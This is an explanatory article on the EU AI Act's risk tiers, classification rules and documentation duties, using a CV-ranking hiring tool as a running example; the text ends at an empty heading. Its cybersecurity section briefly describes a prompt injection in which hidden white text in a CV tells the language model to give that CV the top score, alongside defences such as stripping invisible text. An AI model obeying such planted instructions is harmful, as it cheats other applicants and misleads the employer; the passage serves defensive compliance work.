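# The EU AI Act's risk tiers and the documentation duties for the most capable AI models

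## What does the AI Act regulate, and who must comply with it?

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It sets rules for companies and public bodies that develop AI, sell it or use it in their work. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but many of its provisions began to apply later and some still do not. In her *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, Nathalie Smuha observes that the EU chose binding rules, while regulators elsewhere had mostly responded to the risks of AI with ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations.

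According to the European Commission, the EU's executive body, the Act aims to promote the uptake of AI and to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Much of the law follows the pattern of EU product safety legislation. A company that wants to sell a medical device in Europe, for example, must first show that the device meets certain requirements, keep the evidence, and put a CE mark on the product. The Act extends that procedure to AI used for sensitive purposes. It has separate rules for models that have no single purpose, such as those behind today's chatbots.

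### Systems and models

Article 3 of the Act, in the European Commission's online edition, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce an output, which may be a prediction, a recommendation, a decision or content such as text or images. A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different systems.

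A chatbot shows the difference between an AI system and an AI model. The product that people open in a browser is the system, with a box to type in, a store of past conversations and perhaps a web search. The model inside it is a large language model, the trained network that produces the text. Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, states that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system (ai-act-law.eu edition). The same model can also be used in quite different products, including products made by other companies that pay for access to it.

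The Act classifies AI systems and general-purpose AI (GPAI) models separately. It sorts systems mainly by use, into four levels: prohibited practices, high-risk systems, systems with transparency duties, and all other systems, which have no specific requirements. It sorts GPAI models by capability. Some duties apply to all GPAI models, and more apply to the most capable ones, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk".

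Now suppose a software firm uses the chatbot's model to build a tool that ranks job applications. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of high-risk AI, so the new tool must meet the full requirements for high-risk systems. The chatbot mainly has to let people know that they are talking to a machine. The model's classification stays the same, and its developer's duties still apply in both products because recital 97 extends the model rules to models that form part of a system.

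The Act has no category for AI agents, programs that carry out actions as well as answer questions. According to the European Commission, an agent will typically contain a GPAI model and, because it usually has some form of interface, also count as an AI system, so the rules for models and the rules for systems both apply.

The line between an AI model and an AI system is not always clear. Article 3, as amended, contains 70 definitions but does not define "AI model", even though it defines a general-purpose AI model as a kind of AI model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds the same gap across governance documents, which tend to define models only by reference to systems or through particular subtypes, and argues that this makes it hard to divide duties between model providers and system providers. For example, it can be unclear whether a filter that screens a chatbot's answers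 before the user sees them is part of the model or the system. The model's developer has to account for the filter if it is part of the model, but whoever built the product has to do so if it is part of the system.

### Providers, deployers and the EU market

Most of the Act's duties fall on the provider. A provider is whoever develops an AI system or a GPAI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether for payment or free of charge. A company that hires a contractor to train a model and then sells the model under its own brand can therefore be the provider. For AI systems, putting one into service under the provider's own name or trademark is also enough. A deployer is whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity.

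In the recruitment example, the laboratory that trained the model is the provider of both the model and the laboratory's own chatbot. The software firm is the provider of the CV-ranking tool. A retailer that uses the tool to fill vacancies is its deployer, and the applicants are "affected persons" under the Act.

The rules on systems apply to several of these parties, as well as to importers and distributors, while the rules on GPAI models apply only to the model's provider. According to the European Commission, for example, an employer that buys its staff licences for a model already on the EU market is not the provider of that model and does not have to verify that the model complies with the Act.

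A company that modifies someone else's model can itself become a provider. The European Commission considers it one if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Using more than a third of the original model's training computation is an indication of such a change, though few modifications today come close to that amount. The new provider has to document only the modification and its training data, according to the Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for model providers.

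"Placing on the market" means supplying a system or model on the EU market for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. The Commission counts forms of supply such as downloads, cloud services, integration into an app, and access through an API, which lets one program call another. A free release of an open-source model can also count. Use inside the developer's own company can count too, at least where it is essential to a product or service for others on the EU market or affects the rights of people in the EU.

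Because these duties attach to supplying the market, Article 2, in the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers providers that place systems or models on the EU market wherever they are based. For systems, it also covers providers and deployers outside the EU when the system's output is used in the EU. For example, the Act covers an American company that uses servers in Ohio to rank applicants for a client in Milan, even if it never sells the software in Europe. A model provider from outside the EU must generally also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing the model on the market there, though some open-source models are exempt.

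Article 2 also takes several things out of the Act:

- AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes;
- systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research;
- research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, other than testing in real-world conditions;
- free and open-source systems, unless they are high-risk or fall under the prohibitions or the transparency rules.

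The last of these exemptions applies to AI systems. Open-source GPAI models have a separate exemption, which does not cover the most capable models.

### Which texts bind

People often use "the AI Act" to refer to several documents with very different legal force. The Regulation itself ranks highest. An EU regulation applies as law in every member state without a national statute. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law usually called the AI Omnibus, closes with the standard wording that it is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable". The Commission may change certain parts of the Act, including the list of high-risk uses in Annex III and the computing threshold for the most capable models, by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. A delegated act cannot take effect if the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states'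 governments, objects within three months. Either institution may extend that period by three more months.

Harmonised standards are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. They are voluntary, but a provider that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirement the standard covers. This presumption is useful because the Act's requirements are general. For example, the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but does not specify which test to run.

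The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models explain how it interprets the Act. The Commission says that the guidelines are not legally binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but that it will base its enforcement on them. A provider that disagrees may act on its own interpretation, but should expect to defend it in court.

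The guidelines also matter more than their status suggests, because the Act leaves them so much to fill in. The Act's definition of a GPAI model contains no number, so in practice developers use the guidelines' threshold, which covers models that were trained with more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of training) and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Act itself sets the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, above which a model is presumed to be among the most capable. Because the 10^23 figure appears only in the guidelines, a provider can argue that it is a poor reading of the law. The 10^25 figure is legally binding, though the Act allows a provider to argue that its own model is an exception.

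The Code of Practice of July 2025 is voluntary. It describes measures that providers of GPAI models can use to show that they meet their obligations, and the Commission has assessed it as adequate for that purpose. A provider that does not use the code must explain why its own measures are adequate, and the Commission judges the explanation. The Commission reports in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have signed. Signing does not give a provider the protection that a harmonised standard gives. According to the recitals of the Omnibus, the EU's amending regulation, codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. The Omnibus therefore removed the Commission's power to approve such codes by implementing act.

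### From the 2021 proposal to the AI Omnibus

The Act's two-part structure comes from its history. The Commission's 2021 proposal listed purposes for which AI was unacceptable or risky and attached duties to them. This approach works for a tool that scores exams, but less well for a model that can write a poem, a contract or malware, because its developer cannot list in advance what customers will do with it. During the negotiations, the legislators added a separate chapter on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, despite resistance from some governments in 2023. According to European Sources Online, Parliament settled its negotiating position on 14 June 2023, and the negotiators reached an informal agreement on 9 December. Parliament and the Council formally approved the Act in March and May 2024 respectively, and it appeared in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, on 12 July 2024.

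In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, mainly because the harmonised standards were late and many member states had not set up their supervisory authorities. Under its proposal, the new start date depended on when standards and other support became available, with a maximum delay of 16 months for the uses in Annex III and 12 months for AI in regulated products. The legislators instead set fixed start dates at the end of those maximum delays, so providers now know when their duties begin, whether or not the standards are ready by then.

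Accounts differ on when the Omnibus was adopted because several events could count as its adoption. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the Council adopted its decision on 29 June, and the two presidents signed the text on 8 July. The Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would otherwise have started to apply to Annex III systems.

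Besides moving dates, the Omnibus added a prohibition on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It moved AI in machinery from the Act's direct requirements to the machinery legislation, and it gave the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises model providers, a larger role in supervising AI systems. It also softened the AI literacy duty, so that providers and deployers must now support the development of their staff's knowledge rather than ensure a sufficient level of it. The Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank, judges in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* that the amendments left the core obligations untouched. That is a fair description for the duties on model providers.

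The dates below follow the Official Journal and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of GPAI model providers; rules on EU and national supervisory bodies |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency duties for systems such as chatbots; enforcement against GPAI model providers |
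| 2 December 2026 | Ninth prohibition (non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material); end of the transition for marking AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in the areas listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I |

Model providers had duties for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Article 113, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, started the chapter on GPAI models in August 2025 but delayed Article 101, which covers fines for model providers. The Commission's other enforcement powers over these providers, such as demanding information or access to a model, are in a chapter that Article 113 does not list for August 2025, so they also began on the Act's general starting date, 2 August 2026. The December deadline for the marking rule in the fourth row applied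 only to generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026. Newer systems had to mark their output from the start.

By December 2026, the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which legislators added last, are in force and enforceable. The rules for high-risk systems, around which the Commission designed its original proposal, take effect a year or more later.

A high-risk system that reaches the market before the relevant date in the table is exempt from the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. One unit sold before that date also exempts later units of the same type and model. This gives providers a reason to launch early and avoid significant design changes afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

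Providers of GPAI models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission treats all versions that a provider derives from the same large pre-training run (the long first phase of training) as one model, so a version released under a new name in late 2026 may also qualify for that deadline. Outsiders cannot always tell whether it does, because that can depend on training details the developer has not published.

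## How does the Act decide which risk tier an AI system belongs to?

The provider of an AI system classifies it before putting it on the market, by working through four questions. Is the product an AI system within the Act's scope? Does Article 5 prohibit the practice? Does Article 6 make the system high-risk? Does Article 50 require someone to disclose that AI is involved? If Articles 5, 6 and 50 do not apply, the Act imposes no duties specific to the system's tier. A high-risk system can also require disclosure, so its provider still has to check Article 50.

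Most of the difficulty lies in Article 6. The fullest guide to it is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation on 19 May. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a vendor's compliance guide, the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. None had appeared by early December. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, though the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, in *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, expects national authorities to follow the Commission's approach. The draft predates the final text of the AI Omnibus, so parts of it discuss wording that has since changed.

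### Scope and prohibited practices

The first question is whether the software is an AI system at all. Much ordinary software is not, because recital 12 excludes systems that only carry out rules people wrote. Suppose an employer's program rejects every application that lacks a work permit, because a programmer wrote that rule. The program affects who gets a job, but it is not an AI system. If the program had instead learned from past hiring decisions which applications to reject, it would be an AI system. The exclusions in Article 2 also apply at this stage.

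Article 5 then prohibits certain practices outright. The European Commission lists nine, of which eight were in the original Act:

- harmful manipulation and deception;
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities;
- social scoring;
- assessing or predicting the risk that an individual will commit a crime;
- untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases;
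- emotion recognition in workplaces and schools;
- biometric categorisation to deduce certain protected characteristics;
- real-time remote biometric identification for law enforcement in public places.

Several of these bans have exceptions, and a system that falls under one is usually classed as high-risk. For example, an employer may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons, but the European Commission treats such a system as high-risk, along with emotion recognition outside workplaces and schools. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up edition, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The ban therefore covers software that judges workers' moods from the rhythm of their typing, but not software that judges them from the words they type.

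The ninth practice on the Commission's list became illegal on 2 December 2026. The Omnibus added it to Article 5 as two points. Point (ba) covers AI that generates or manipulates realistic intimate or sexual material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material. The Commission counts the two as one practice, as does the law firm Steptoe in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* counts them separately, for a total of ten.

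A system can fall under the new ban even if nobody designed it to produce the banned material. Under the European Union's amending text, a provider breaks the law if the system's intended purpose is to produce such material. A provider also breaks the law if the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome that users can obtain without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse. The recitals mention filtered training data, refusal training, output classifiers and abuse detection as possible safeguards. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The maker of a general image generator therefore has to keep its filters up to date to stay outside Article 5.

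The ban applies to deployers only if they use a system for the purpose of making the material. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so the ban does not cover someone at home who makes a sexual deepfake of a neighbour. Other laws, including criminal law, have to deal with that case. The ban also excludes unrealistic depictions and retouching that does not expose more of the person. For child abuse material, it exempts activities that national law permits, such as work on criminal proceedings and tests of whether a system complies.

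### AI in regulated products

Article 6 has two routes into the high-risk tier, one for products that EU safety law already regulates and one for particular uses of AI.

Under the product route in Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk only if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. Second, the product must require a third-party conformity assessment before it goes on sale, normally by an independent testing organisation called a notified body. The European Commission says many consumer systems, such as smart home appliances, will fail at least one of these conditions.

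Annex I lists laws rather than individual products. These laws cover toys, lifts, radio equipment, pressure equipment, gas appliances, medical devices, vehicles and aircraft, among other things. The Act's requirements apply directly to high-risk AI in products under Section A of the annex. Products under Section B include vehicles, aircraft and, since the Omnibus, machinery. For these, the Act does little more than classify the AI, and the legislation for each sector is meant to adopt corresponding requirements.

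A component is a safety component if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, like a vision system that stops a factory robot when someone walks into its cell. It is also one if its failure would endanger health, safety or property, whatever the provider intended. The Commission's examples of this second kind include software that controls when lift doors close. Its maker may only want the lift to run efficiently, but a fault could injure a passenger. Software that makes a gas boiler burn more efficiently is also a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. Software that only plans the heating around a household's habits is not, because a fault would leave a room cold or raise the bill.

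The Omnibus added much of this reasoning to the Act. The new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of matters such as convenience, performance optimisation or quality control. Article 6(1b) then re-includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, so the boiler software still counts. The definition of a safety component in Article 3 mentions property but Article 6(1b) does not, which makes it hard to classify an efficiency tool whose failure could flood an empty building but not hurt anyone.

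The second condition, third-party assessment, depends on what the product law requires. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. The European Commission considers that using this option does not take a system out of the high-risk tier, because manufacturers could otherwise choose their own classification. Under the Omnibus, manufacturers keep this option even if their product contains high-risk AI, provided they also follow standards or common specifications that cover the Act's requirements. Under another amendment, Article 6(1c), a third-party assessment does not count if the product needs it solely for reasons other than health and safety, such as radio interference.

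Diagnostic software in a medical device will usually be high-risk. For example, a program that reads chest scans and marks possible tumours meets the first condition whether it is sold separately or built into a scanner. If its maker sells it separately for that purpose, the program is itself a medical device. If it is built into a scanner, it is a component whose failure can endanger a patient, and the Commission counts false negatives, such as a missed tumour, as failures.

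The program's class under the EU's Medical Device Regulation determines whether it meets the second condition. Software that informs diagnostic decisions generally belongs to class IIa or higher, and those classes require assessment by a notified body. Such a program is therefore high-risk. Because medical device law is in Section A of Annex I, the device's normal conformity assessment also covers the Act's requirements. A billing program in the same scanner would not be high-risk by this route, because it has no safety function and its failure would not endanger anyone.

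### The uses listed in Annex III

Under the use route, in Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its intended purpose includes one of the uses in Annex III, which cover eight areas. This route applies whether or not the AI belongs to a regulated product. The table summarizes the main uses, following the European Commission's draft.

| Area | Main uses on the list |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Remote identification; categorisation by sensitive characteristics; emotion recognition |
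| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity |
| Education and training | Admission; marking; deciding the level of education a person should receive; detecting cheating in tests |
| Employment | Recruitment; decisions on terms, promotion and dismissal; allocating tasks by behaviour or personal traits; monitoring staff |
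| Essential services | Eligibility for public benefits; credit scoring; pricing of life and health insurance; handling emergency calls |
| Law enforcement | Assessing the risk of becoming a victim or an offender; lie detectors; reliability of evidence; profiling in investigations |
| Migration and borders | Lie detectors; risk assessment of travellers; examining asylum, visa and residence applications; identifying people |
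| Justice and democracy | Assisting judges or alternative dispute resolution; influencing elections or referendums |

A system in one of the eight areas can be high-risk only if its use is on the Act's list, and according to the Commission, most AI systems in those areas are not. For example, software that answers new employees' questions about company policy belongs to the employment area but is not on the list, because it neither selects nor evaluates anyone. The Commission must review the list every year.

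Whether a system falls under a listed use depends on the purpose its provider intends for it. The provider sets out that purpose in its instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation, and has to assess it before the system goes on the market. A system can therefore be high-risk before anyone has used it.

Having a person make the final decision does not change the classification either. The Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, and that human oversight is already required for high-risk systems. If adding a reviewer were enough to take a system out of the high-risk tier, a provider could avoid the other requirements by meeting this one.

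Small differences in purpose can change a system's risk tier. An automated border gate that compares a traveller's face with the photograph in their passport is only verifying an identity, which Annex III does not list. If the gate also checks the face against an Interpol database, it becomes a remote identification system. A tool that estimates the creditworthiness of companies is not high-risk, because the Annex III entry on creditworthiness concerns natural persons. Software that an accounting firm uses to detect money laundering does not fall under law enforcement, since the firm is meeting its own legal obligations and not acting on behalf of the police.

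The tool that ranks job applicants is a much clearer case. It is an AI system, and ranking applicants is not a prohibited practice. Annex III lists AI for recruitment and selection, including analysing and filtering applications and evaluating candidates. One of the European Commission's examples is a tool that compares CVs with a job description and produces scores, a list of the top five candidates or labels such as "high fit". Recruiters can override it, but its rankings are a primary input to their decisions. Under the Commission's approach, the tool only has to appreciably influence the decision, not determine who gets the job. It is therefore high-risk, unless one of the Act's exemptions applies.

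### The four exemptions

Article 6(3) exempts a system that has an Annex III use if it performs one of four limited functions. The exemptions do not cover AI that is high-risk by the product route. The four functions are:

- performing a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents;
- improving the result of a human activity that is already complete, such as the wording of a finished text;
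- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, such as unusual marks from one teacher, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- preparing for an assessment, for example by indexing files or finding the legal provisions that apply.

One function is enough, and there is no further test of whether the system is dangerous in practice. The European Commission reads the exemptions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. All four exemptions are based on the idea that the system should not materially influence the outcome of a decision.

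In one of the Commission's examples, software in a visa office is exempt if it converts scanned documents into text, files them in fixed folders and marks exact duplicates. It loses the exemption if it labels documents "useful" or "less useful", hides some of them or suggests how credible the applicant is. In another, software in a benefits office is exempt if it gives an official the relevant law and internal guidelines, but not if it recommends a decision in a particular case. A system that improves finished work can flag errors or contradictions and still be exempt, but not if it proposes a substantially different solution.

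The exemption for detecting patterns allows the system a larger role, in which it may compare a completed decision with earlier ones and report a discrepancy. The reviewer may then change the decision. The Commission requires this review to be meaningful and comprehensive, so the system has to explain any discrepancy it reports.

The European Commission describes a tool that recognises the information in CVs and stores it in a database that recruiters can search. It concludes that the tool is exempt because it has a limited function and no material impact on who is recruited. The draft calls this a narrow procedural task but cites point (d) of Article 6(3), which exempts preparatory tasks. The error does not affect whether the tool is exempt.

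The limits of this example are less certain. In another example, which the Commission considers high-risk, recruiters enter criteria such as years of experience and technical skills, and the tool searches CV databases and online profiles to produce a shortlist. Yet a recruiter might enter the same criteria in the exempt database's search box. The distinction seems to be whether the tool returns the records a recruiter asks for or chooses suitable people, but many search functions do some of both, especially those that sort results by relevance. A provider that wants to keep the exemption would be safest with literal filters and a neutral order, such as by date.

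#### Profiling

A system with an Annex III use is always high-risk if it profiles people, even if it performs one of the four functions. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their work performance, health, reliability or behaviour. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve a prediction or judgement about them.

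Under this rule, none of the exemptions can apply to the tool that ranks applicants, because it uses their personal data to judge how well they would do a job. The tool that organises CVs handles much the same data but only records what the applicants wrote.

A system can be high-risk because it profiles people other than those the decision concerns. The European Commission gives the example of a system that looks for departures from a company's past hiring decisions, which would normally fit the exemption for detecting patterns. If the system also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conducted the interviews, it is profiling them and becomes high-risk. A similar system that audits past decisions with anonymised data remains exempt.

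#### What an exempted provider still owes

The provider decides whether an exemption applies and does not need anyone's approval. It must document its assessment before the system goes on the market and give that documentation to an authority on request. According to the European Commission, the assessment should describe the system's intended purpose, explain why Annex III covers the system, state which exemption applies and why, and explain why the system does not profile people.

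The provider must also register the system in a public EU database. The European Union kept this duty in the Omnibus because it considers registration still crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, but it removed two items that providers had to enter: a short summary of why the provider considers the system not to be high-risk, and the list of member states where the system is available. The public can still see which exemption a provider relies on, but must rely on authorities to examine the reasons. Authorities can reclassify a system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the high-risk rules.

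### General-purpose systems and agents

A test based on intended purpose is hard to apply to a chatbot, which people can use for almost anything. The European Commission says that if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the provider will be treated as intending those uses too. The system is then high-risk, particularly if such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

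A sentence in the terms of service is not enough to prevent this. The Commission looks at the whole presentation of the product, including its advertising, examples, usage policy and technical documentation. If a company's terms forbid using its chatbot to select staff, but its website shows a manager asking the chatbot to choose the best of twenty CVs, the website would override the exclusion in the terms.

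The Commission's position is open to challenge, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question. Article 3 defines intended purpose as the use the provider specifies, and reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside that purpose. The draft nevertheless uses foreseeability to help decide what the purpose is. A provider could argue that failing to exclude recruitment is not the same as specifying it. But a company that advertises a product for every kind of office work has arguably specified recruitment too.

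Under the draft, a general chatbot is therefore high-risk if its provider offers it for any purpose without consistently excluding the uses in Annex III. If the provider clearly excludes those uses in all its materials, the chatbot is not high-risk and has only the transparency duties of Article 50. In either case, a chatbot that can produce images must also have the safeguards that keep it outside the new prohibition in Article 5.

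The Omnibus gives providers another reason to write such exclusions. A customer that makes a chatbot high-risk by changing its intended purpose, for example to ranking job applicants, can take on the duties of a provider. The original provider must normally help the customer comply by supplying documentation, technical access and information about known limitations, unless it clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

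The draft has no separate test for AI agents. The European Commission treats connected systems as one if their combined purpose or joint output materially influences a decision about a person. This stops a provider from dividing a high-risk system into parts that each look harmless. Suppose one agent extracts facts from CVs, a second compares them with the job description and a third invites the best matches to an interview. The first agent might be exempt on its own, but as part of the chain it belongs to a high-risk recruitment system.

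Parts that are separable and whose output does not feed into the decision can keep their exemption, such as an agent that only finds a free time for interviews with candidates a recruiter has already chosen. The draft is not entirely consistent on this point. One paragraph includes connected agents only if they serve a high-risk purpose together, while another can be read as denying the exemptions to any system that forms part of an agentic one. The first, narrower version fits the rest of the draft better, since the Commission ties the exemptions throughout to influence on a decision.

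### Disclosure under Article 50

Article 50 applies to four situations, whatever the system's risk tier. A provider must design a system that interacts directly with people so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A provider of a system that generates text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable way. A deployer of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation must inform the people exposed to it. A deployer must disclose deepfakes. It must also disclose AI-generated text that it publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Further exceptions apply, including for some uses in criminal investigations.

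An AI system can be high-risk and also have transparency duties, although descriptions of the Act often place systems with these duties in a separate tier below high-risk. The European Commission gives the example of a system that scores job applicants' spoken answers and may talk to them through an avatar. The scoring makes the system high-risk, and if it talks to applicants, they must be told they are talking to AI. Applicants already have the right to be told this, but the high-risk rules for recruitment do not apply yet.

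An exemption under Article 6(3) does not remove the duty to disclose that a system is an AI. An assistant that only schedules interviews is exempt from the high-risk rules, but it must still make clear to candidates that it is a machine if it chats with them.

Some systems, such as spam filters, fall outside all these categories. Their providers and deployers must still support AI literacy among their staff, and other laws, including the GDPR, still apply.

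## What must the provider of a high-risk system document?

The provider of a high-risk system must meet the requirements of Articles 9 to 15, keep a technical file that demonstrates compliance, and assess the system before putting it on the market. For the tool that ranks job applicants, these duties start on 2 December 2027.

| Article | What it requires | Record it produces |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | A risk management process that runs throughout the system's life | Description of the process, the risks and the measures against them |
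| 10 | Relevant, sufficiently representative data, as complete and free of errors as possible | Datasheets on the data's origin, selection, labelling and cleaning |
| 11 | Technical documentation, ready before launch and kept current | The technical file |
| 12 | Automatic recording of events while the system runs | Logs |
| 13 | Enough transparency for deployers to use the system properly | Instructions for use |
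| 14 | A design that lets people understand, override and stop the system | Assessment of the necessary oversight measures |
| 15 | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Metrics, test reports and a description of security measures |

Many of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems concern how a provider organises its work. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) splits Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements, of which 40 prescribe a process, 20 prescribe a document and 27 address a risk specific to AI, such as biased training data. These counts are approximate because the four raters who sorted the requirements were all AI engineers or researchers from one institution, and they agreed least about which requirements address AI-specific risks.

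All 18 requirements in Article 9 count as process requirements, because the Act leaves providers to find the risks of their own systems. The value of the whole file therefore depends heavily on how thoroughly the provider looks for them. For example, a firm that never considers whether its tool might penalise people for career breaks will not test for that or report it.

Article 10 requires providers to look for bias in their data, which can be difficult without knowing, for example, which applicants have a disability. The Omnibus moved the rules on using such sensitive data into a new Article 4a. Under the amended text, a provider may use it only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. The provider must also protect the sensitive data, keep it from other parties, delete it once the bias is corrected and record why it was necessary.

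### What goes into the technical file

*Annex IV* of the AI Act lists the file's minimum contents in nine points. The first is a general description of the system, including its purpose, version, hardware, user interface and instructions. The second covers development: the methods, any pre-trained models from other companies, the main design choices and assumptions, what the system optimises for, the data, the computing resources and the tests. The people responsible must sign and date the test reports.

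The third point covers the system's capabilities and limits, including its accuracy for particular groups of people and its foreseeable unintended outcomes. The provider must then explain why the performance metrics suit the system, describe its risk management and list the changes it makes over the system's life. It must also name the harmonised standards it applied or, if it applied none, describe in detail how it met the requirements. The last two items are a copy of the EU declaration of conformity and a plan for monitoring performance after the system goes on sale.

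The technical documentation can be very detailed in practice. AESIA, the Spanish agency for the supervision of AI, has published non-binding guides to the high-risk requirements. In its guide to technical documentation, AESIA (2025) advises providers to list every software component, with its version and the dates they added and updated it. Providers must keep the documentation available to authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market.

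Smaller firms may use a simplified form, which the Commission must produce and notified bodies must accept. The Omnibus extended this option to "small mid-caps", which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as companies with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets.

A provider that builds on someone else's model may not know enough to complete the file alone. Article 25 therefore requires a written agreement that sets out the information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

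### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in the hiring tool

Article 15 sets no metric and no minimum score for accuracy. Accuracy here means how well a system performs its task, which can differ greatly from its share of correct answers. If only two in every hundred applicants are suitable, a tool that rejects everyone is right 98% of the time but finds none of the suitable applicants.

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) identifies four choices the provider must make: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and what score is good enough. Each involves a judgement about which errors matter most. For the hiring tool, the provider must decide whether it is worse to overlook a good applicant or to waste a recruiter's time on a poor one.

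The closest official example is a system for promoting employees in AESIA's guide to accuracy. The provider that AESIA (2025) imagines uses discounted cumulative gain (DCG), a score for ranked lists. Each person has a grade for suitability, g, and grades count for less further down the list:

DCG = g₁/log₂(2) + g₂/log₂(3) + g₃/log₂(4) + …

Suppose experienced recruiters grade three applicants 3, 2 and 0, and the tool ranks the applicant graded 0 second and the one graded 2 third. This ranking scores 3 + 0 + 1 = 4. The correct order would score about 4.26, so the tool achieves 94% of the maximum despite ranking an unsuitable person above a suitable one. The provider would have to report this result in the file and explain why the metric suits the tool's purpose.

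The provider should also explain where the grades came from. If they reflect the company's past hiring decisions, a high score shows only that the tool repeats those decisions, including any prejudice in them. The provider also needs separate results for relevant groups, such as women and men or applicants with foreign qualifications, because a good average can hide a poor result for one group. The instructions for use must also include the accuracy levels and metrics, so that the employer can read them.

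For robustness, the European Commission's *Article 15* requires a system to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. The provider of the hiring tool could test it with scanned CVs, missing dates and unusual job titles, and check that rewording a CV does not greatly change its rank. If the software cannot read a document, it could send the application to a recruiter instead of placing it last. The file would record the tests, the results and this fallback.

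If a tool keeps learning after its release, its documentation also needs an entry on feedback loops. Recruiters mostly interview the people the tool ranks highly, so most new hires come from that group. If the tool then learns from those hires as examples of suitable applicants, this will reinforce its earlier rankings. The provider could reduce this effect by having recruiters regularly assess a random sample of low-ranked applicants.

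The cybersecurity entry covers deliberate attacks. For example, an applicant might hide white text in a CV that instructs the language model to give the CV the top score. Someone might also tamper with the training data or a pre-trained component, or try to extract other applicants' details. The provider must describe its defences, which could include removing any text a human reader would not see. Under the Omnibus, a system that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, also meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15.

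Robustness and cybersecurity can be hard to separate. Article 15 refers to attacks by "unauthorised third parties", but an applicant is entitled to submit a CV, and some will stuff it with keywords without regarding this as an attack. According to Mondaq's *AESIA's specialised technical guides to support compliance*, the Spanish agency treats cybersecurity as essential to robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the provisions on both. A cautious provider would test for manipulated CVs and refer to the results under both headings.

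### Who assesses the system

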